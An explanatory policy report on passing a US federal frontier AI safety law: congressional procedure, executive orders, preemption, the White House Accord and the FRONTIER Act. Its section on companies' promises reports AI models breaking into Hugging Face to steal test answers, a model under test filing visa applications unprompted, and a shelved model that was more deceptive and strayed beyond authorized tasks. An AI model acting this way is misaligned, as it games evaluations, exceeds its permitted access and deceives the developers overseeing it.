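# Passing a US federal law on frontier AI safety: the obstacles in Congress and the bodies that can already act on model release

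## How a national AI law is made and who can act without one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed safety rules for these companies. Their bills often use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers to cover. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill at the center of the debate, covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors are concerned about catastrophic risk, which the bills define in terms such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Some proposals would make developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits.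 Others would let the government stop a model's release. A company releases a model when it offers it to outsiders as a service or publishes its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy.

In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress had enacted no statute giving broad authority over the development or use of AI, only narrower provisions. That is still true in December 2026, so a company about to release a frontier model has to consider state laws, its own promises, and any older federal statutes that apply.

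### From bill to statute

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, though the idea may come from the president, a company or an advocacy group. The bill then goes to committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the Speaker of the House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as the lead, while the Senate nearly always chooses the single committee whose subject predominates. The way a sponsor drafts a bill therefore affects which committees handle it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security power to shut down AI systems, is before the House Homeland Security Committee. A bill that gave the same power to the Commerce Department might well have gone to a different committee.

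Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. The committee can choose to hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups testify. To advance, a bill almost always needs a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes to the text. If a majority then votes to report the bill, it goes onto a list of measures eligible for a vote of the whole chamber.

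Many bills get no further than that list. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had passed through House committees over the summer; none had reached the floor by September 17. The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills do. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the House Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to write terms of debate for that bill. A simple majority can then pass it, so a united House majority can move quickly when its leaders want to.

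In the Senate, by contrast, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can prolong debate to prevent a final vote, which is called a filibuster. Senators can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and if 60 of the 100 senators then vote yes, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. The final vote needs only a majority, but a contested bill first needs 60 votes for cloture, and may need them twice because senators can also filibuster the decision to take up the bill. On November 9, 2026, for example, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data-center electricity costs, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill still faced amendments and a vote on passage. Senators often avoid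 this procedure by agreeing unanimously on a timetable, but a single objection can block such an agreement.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first passed. When it does not, the two exchange amended versions, or each appoints members to a conference committee, which negotiates a compromise that neither chamber can amend.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress adjourns before the ten days end. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. The Congressional Research Service notes that because overrides are rare, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process.

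A bill must pass within a single two-year Congress. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies. That includes the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and any of Saxena's eleven bills still waiting for a vote. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and a new referral, and the committee votes of 2026 do not carry over. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the lead sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the outgoing Congress to pass it in its last weeks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. A party that has just won an election does gain one advantage from starting over, because it can write the new text to suit its new majority.

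### Authority and money

Congress normally authorizes programs and funds them in separate laws, so a safety statute would not by itself pay for its enforcement. An authorization creates or continues an agency or program and sets out what it may do. It often specifies an amount of money, but the agency cannot spend it until Congress also passes an appropriation, which it ordinarily does one fiscal year at a time.

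The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. If Congress passed a law ordering CAISI to examine every frontier model before release, the office would have no extra money for examiners until an appropriations act supplied it. The members who write those acts can also withhold money from a program they dislike, or forbid an agency to spend anything on a particular task that year, without changing the law that authorized the work.

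A federal agency also has no general power to tell companies what to do. It has only the powers that acts of Congress give it, known as its statutory authority, and a company can ask a court to throw out an order that goes beyond them. The AI Kill Switch Act is a good example of how Congress would grant such a power. The bill gives the Department of Homeland Security authority over companies whose systems are trained with computing that costs more than $100 million. If a company makes its system available to outsiders, it must also have taken in at least $500 million from doing so in the previous year to be covered. Within 90 days of enactment, the department must write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It may also issue an emergency order for a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million for each day a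 company defies the order. If the department published the same rules without such a statute, companies would not have to obey them.

Rulemaking is how an agency turns a statute into detailed obligations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, responds to the significant ones, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. For a contested subject this often takes more than a year, so finishing in 90 days would be very fast. If the statute allows it, an agency can also issue an order, which applies to a particular company and may take effect much sooner.

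Companies can usually challenge an agency's rule or order in court. Judges set it aside when the agency has exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give a reasoned explanation. The Supreme Court has recently made this review stricter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to any reasonable reading by the agency as they had before. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a decades-old statute written for another purpose would probably have trouble under both decisions.

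The president can act faster than Congress by issuing an executive order, a written directive to the agencies. But no statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, and Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders* that their legal effect varies with the circumstances. According to a 1957 House committee study, quoted by the Congressional Research Service in *Executive Orders and Proclamations*, the closely related presidential proclamation is "at best hortatory" without a grant of power from the Constitution or a statute. In the classic case, from 1952, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no authority to order his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills during a labor dispute. An order can tell officials how to use the powers they already have, but it cannot give them new powers over private companies.

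Two of President Trump's orders on AI show where that limit falls. The order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models. Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the text rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier order, of December 2025, looked to the Federal Communications Commission for a national standard on what AI companies must report and disclose. Sehgal (2026) noted in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Vermont legislators, that the commission regulates telecommunications and that Congress has never given it clear authority over AI development.

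The government can apply old laws to new products. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described the order as a blanket ban in practice.

### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can override a state one, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it overrides. Courts can also find that Congress implied preemption, either because federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room (field preemption) or because the state law conflicts with the federal one (conflict preemption). However, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* describes a presumption that federal law leaves the states'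 traditional powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Congress can also add a savings clause, which shields certain kinds of state law from preemption.

The wording of a federal law would determine which state rules stay in force. Illinois, for example, will require frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If Congress required an audit every two years and barred states from imposing their own audit rules, the Illinois requirement would no longer apply, and developers there would face half as many audits. If Congress instead made the two-year audit a federal minimum, which replaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place, the annual audit would stay in force. People in this debate also call a federal minimum a "floor" and a standard that states may not exceed a "ceiling".

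Congress is also better placed than the president to preempt state AI laws. The December 2025 order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, but its lawyers have to rely on the Constitution and existing statutes. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) judged it "far from certain" that the effort would succeed.

### The position in December 2026

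As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier safety laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. A Minnesota recount brought their House total to 260 seats against 173 for the Republicans, as Commander (2026) reported in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favored to win them, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The Senate margin will be 56 to 44, after CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) called the last race. Democrats will be able to set the agenda in both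 chambers, but they will lack 60 votes in the Senate and two-thirds in either house, and Trump remains president. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he said after the election, in an interview that Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quoted.

The four main positions on what Washington should do overlap, and a single bill may combine more than one. According to Tam's *United States*, the Trump administration has largely favored voluntary commitments by the companies and federal testing of their models. Much of the technology industry wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for this at a Washington conference on December 1, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts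 Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act and is now revising it, wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. Others want the federal government to have the power to block a model's release. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.

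## The case for voluntary commitments and federal testing

The Trump administration wants frontier developers to police themselves and federal agencies to test their models by agreement. In September 2026, Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and said they understood the need for it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he has also ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it.

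Supporters of this approach expect companies to develop good safety practices through their own work. In a Wall Street Journal interview cited by El Cronista, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's lead official on AI, pointed to finance, where companies helped regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve develop risk models. The comparison gives only limited support to the voluntary approach, because those regulators have statutory authority over the firms and can penalize them.

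The other main argument is that regulation could help China overtake the United States in AI. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, warns that even a 30-day government review gives China time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them. On this view, a licensing system would be worse, since an agency could take much longer than 30 days to decide.

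### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order followed Anthropic's limited release in April of Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Officials who feared AI-driven cyberattacks wanted the government to see such models early, while others feared that safety reviews would hold back innovation. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and some in the industry pushed for 14. Trump planned to sign on May 21 but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly delayed after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed allows 30 days.

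The order gave three officials 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency). They had to consult several White House offices and the commerce secretary, whom the May draft had left out of the consultation. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore advises on the system but does not lead it.

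Their first task was to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, and to choose a threshold score. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

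Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", outside organizations that get early access so they can strengthen their defenses. The government helps choose these partners, but according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, the order gives no selection criteria. Because the 30 days come before the partners' early access, the general public may wait much longer.

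This part of the order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to ask whether its model is covered or to hand the model over. The order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming during the 30 days. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place, and later in June the government used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic.

### The framework of August 2026

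A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House had still not published it by September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

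Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited use of the model.

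The limit on employees' use of the model strengthens the China argument. A review that only delays a launch costs the company some sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. If they have to stop using it for a month, the review slows research too. But a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before release, a risk that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked.

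The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. That exempts the Chinese models that worry US officials most, although a voluntary American review would probably not have covered them. Some smaller American developers of open models dislike the exemption because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Both supporters and skeptics of stricter regulation have criticized the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the framework cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent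 advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

The most useful criticism comes from De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant who accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out for themselves whether the rules applied to them. De Mooy also describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 this summer, when the company limited the model to approved organizations for two weeks. Nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended. Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told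 CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Without published thresholds or results, outsiders cannot tell which models the government has tested or whether the testing changed anything.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies' half of the arrangement is a one-page document that six executives signed with Trump on September 29. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times.

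The Accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company must monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

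The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. The auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could pass such an audit if they worked as designed, even if its model was too dangerous to release.

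The Accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they interpret that differently. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

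Antitrust law could also hinder voluntary commitments. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. Competitors that agree to delay a risky model may have to defend that agreement in court.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the administration announced some after meeting the six companies on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee, according to a White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with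 signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees could therefore meet in January before any audit is complete.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Leading AI companies made similar promises in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced their voluntary commitments, and more companies joined that September. The commitments included testing models for security before release and protecting unreleased weights. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, but Congress never passed a law to follow them.

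*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Some companies may have good reason not to describe their security in public, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Still, two years after the first commitments, the public had no way to check many of them.

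This year's incidents more directly test whether companies can monitor their own models, the Accord's first layer. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. At Anthropic, a model under test submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered a group of incidents in late September and told the department about the applications on October 8. Self-policing requires such disclosure, but this one came almost five months after the first application.

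The administration's response went beyond its own voluntary approach. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up under Clayton a few days earlier, said that reporting and fixing such incidents "is not optional". It cited no statute and did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

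The best evidence for self-restraint is OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). No agency had publicly ordered OpenAI to withhold it.

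This costly decision shows that internal tests can stop a release. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. It was also under unusual scrutiny. The day after the news of the shelving, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do if nobody was watching, or if holding back meant losing its customers to a rival for a year.

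### Companies that decline or leave

The main objection to the voluntary approach is that it does not bind a company that refuses to take part or later drops out. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, and neither signed the Accord. Any of the six signatories could withdraw without breaking a law, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a careful company was losing ground to a less careful one. Experts told Fortune that because of this competition, no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want government-backed rules that hold every company to the same standard at the same time.

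In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse the government's review. The analysis on Mondaq suggests that a developer who declines risks its reputation and closer scrutiny on national-security grounds. The export-control order against Anthropic gave other companies a reason to take that risk seriously. If companies take part because of this pressure, the system is less voluntary than its supporters claim. It also depends on how officials feel about a particular company, and a developer cannot appeal against an informal threat.

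Supporters can reply that binding rules would soon be out of date. De Mooy provides some of the evidence, although the article calls for firmer procedures. Several proposals cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer can stay just under that threshold, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Further training can also make a finished model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. Officials can revise the NSA's benchmark whenever they need to, while Congress would have to pass another law to change a threshold set in statute.

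This is a good argument against fixed numbers in a statute, but a weak one against binding rules in general. Congress could require every frontier developer to submit to review and let an agency update the threshold, as De Mooy recommends. The threshold would still lag somewhat behind the technology because rulemaking is slow, but that seems a smaller problem than letting the least careful developer opt out.

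The new deadlines will give some early evidence on whether self-policing works. By February, reporters should be able to find out whether all six companies have hired auditors and whether their board committees have met, but those promises are easy to keep. It would mean much more if a company held back a model because an auditor had criticized its controls, while its rivals were selling similar models. It would also help if companies began to catch their own models' intrusions before the victims did, and if the government published how many models it had reviewed and with what outcome. If a signatory misses a deadline without consequences, the critics' case will be stronger.

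The administration may itself conclude that voluntary commitments are not enough. The task force is due to report to Trump around the start of February, and its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

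## The case for one national standard in place of state laws

The White House Accord does not change state law, so its signatories remain subject to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and to any that other states pass next year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to replace those laws with one national standard, as do Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the White House and many technology trade associations. Their proposals differ a great deal. Some would have removed state rules without replacing them, while Obernolte's current bill would require incident reports and outside audits.

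### Why supporters want a single standard

A company usually develops a frontier model in one state and offers it in all fifty. Training a separate version for each state would be very expensive, so a strict law in a large state such as California can set the terms for the whole country, including for voters in Ohio who have no say in electing California's legislature. Obernolte and Trahan argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay on preemption, criticizes people who seem content to let the states "effectively set federal policy on AI".

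Supporters also argue that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. At the December 1 conference that Keith covered, Schruers cited online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. A large company can hire lawyers, but a small one may have to stop serving some states. Schruers's association estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. In the same analysis, the association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

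The cost argument works better against some state laws than others. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size, including startups and open-source developers, to publish summaries of their training data, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and companies that can pay for that much computing can also afford lawyers to help them comply. The three laws are also very similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. A developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

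The strongest reason for a federal law on frontier models is that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to supervise their developers well. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument most fully in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, it will probably need close regulation. No state has nearly enough expertise or money for that, and the Constitution leaves national security mainly to the federal government. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so Congress should start building it now.

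Bullock gives the example of Illinois's audit law, which tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Developers pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being easy to deal with. A federal agency with rulemaking power could license them, forbid conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for their work. Similarly, Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to make the company tell the public more.

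This argument assumes that federal officials would use their powers. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thinks a statute would still help because officials would already have the powers if later events changed their minds.

### From the moratorium to the White House framework

Republicans first attempted broad preemption in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. They added a ten-year moratorium on state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that this language could affect laws in five areas, including children's online safety and state agencies' own use of AI. The moratorium came with almost no federal rules to replace the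 state laws. Its supporters tried shortening it to five years, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Cruz, who had championed the Senate version, said in September that the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Late that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense authorization act, a must-pass bill. *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, an opinion article in Mint, objected that the defense bill bypasses the usual hearings and leaves most members with only a yes-or-no vote on a text their leaders wrote. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

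Trump then turned to executive action. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put conditions on some broadband funds and asked officials to recommend legislation.

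The administration has had some success with states without winning a ruling that it can preempt their laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In February, the White House wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader to oppose HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, calling it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

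On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original one is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that Butler leads, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

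On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month, House Republican leaders and the administration hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who wrote the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025, drafted her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her draft suggests that at least some of the 99 senators who voted to remove it objected to that particular moratorium and might accept another kind of national standard.

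### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption of state laws with binding rules. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight of AI, wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support a bill.

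The draft required companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans. Every six months, an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, would check whether each of these companies was managing catastrophic risk adequately. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, whose appropriation was about $15 million. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years.

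Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, and several consumer groups criticized its preemption. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. One of them was Ted Lieu, who had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

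The sponsors then divided the draft into several bills and put its main safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stamped July 22, which is the date of the printed file.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

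The bill counts both the original training run and later training toward its limit of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
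| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, and both tests include its affiliates' amounts. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer. Over the past 36 months it has taken in $4.2 billion and spent $17 billion on AI development. Its spending is well above the minimum for the top tier, but its revenue is too low, so it is a large frontier developer. It needs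 an annual auditor but no verification organization. The bill applies the tests again on the first day of each month, so the company could move up as its revenue grew.

The June draft would have required this company to hire a verification organization if it had earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The July bill therefore exempts some companies that the earlier version would have covered. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the tiers in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), saying that tying coverage to large investments in AI would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

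But the spending test could do that without a revenue test. Under the current wording, a company could spend $20 billion developing a very dangerous model, sell almost nothing, and remain in the lowest tier, where it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

A safety framework is the company's plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, protects the model's weights, responds to incidents and chooses whether to release the model or use it internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements could fix the problem Bullock found with xAI's plan in California.

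The annual auditor would check whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, and report at least every six months. This is a considerable improvement on the audits in the White House Accord, but only developers in the top tier would need the verification organization's review.

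The bill's standard for a developer's precautions is vague. They are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, but it is not obvious how to compare, for example, faster medical research with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an engineered pandemic. Each verification organization would propose its own methods, which the under secretary would have to find adequate before granting a license. Two organizations might still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

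The developer would also choose which licensed organization to hire, so the organizations might still compete to be lenient. The bill would largely protect the organizations from lawsuits if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe. The main deterrent would be the loss of their license, which the under secretary would have to revoke if an organization missed serious failures.

Any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Incidents include stolen weights, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers would send the under secretary summaries of the risks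 from models they use internally, normally every three months.

A company that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue to collect, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. States could therefore help enforce the rules even where they could no longer write them.

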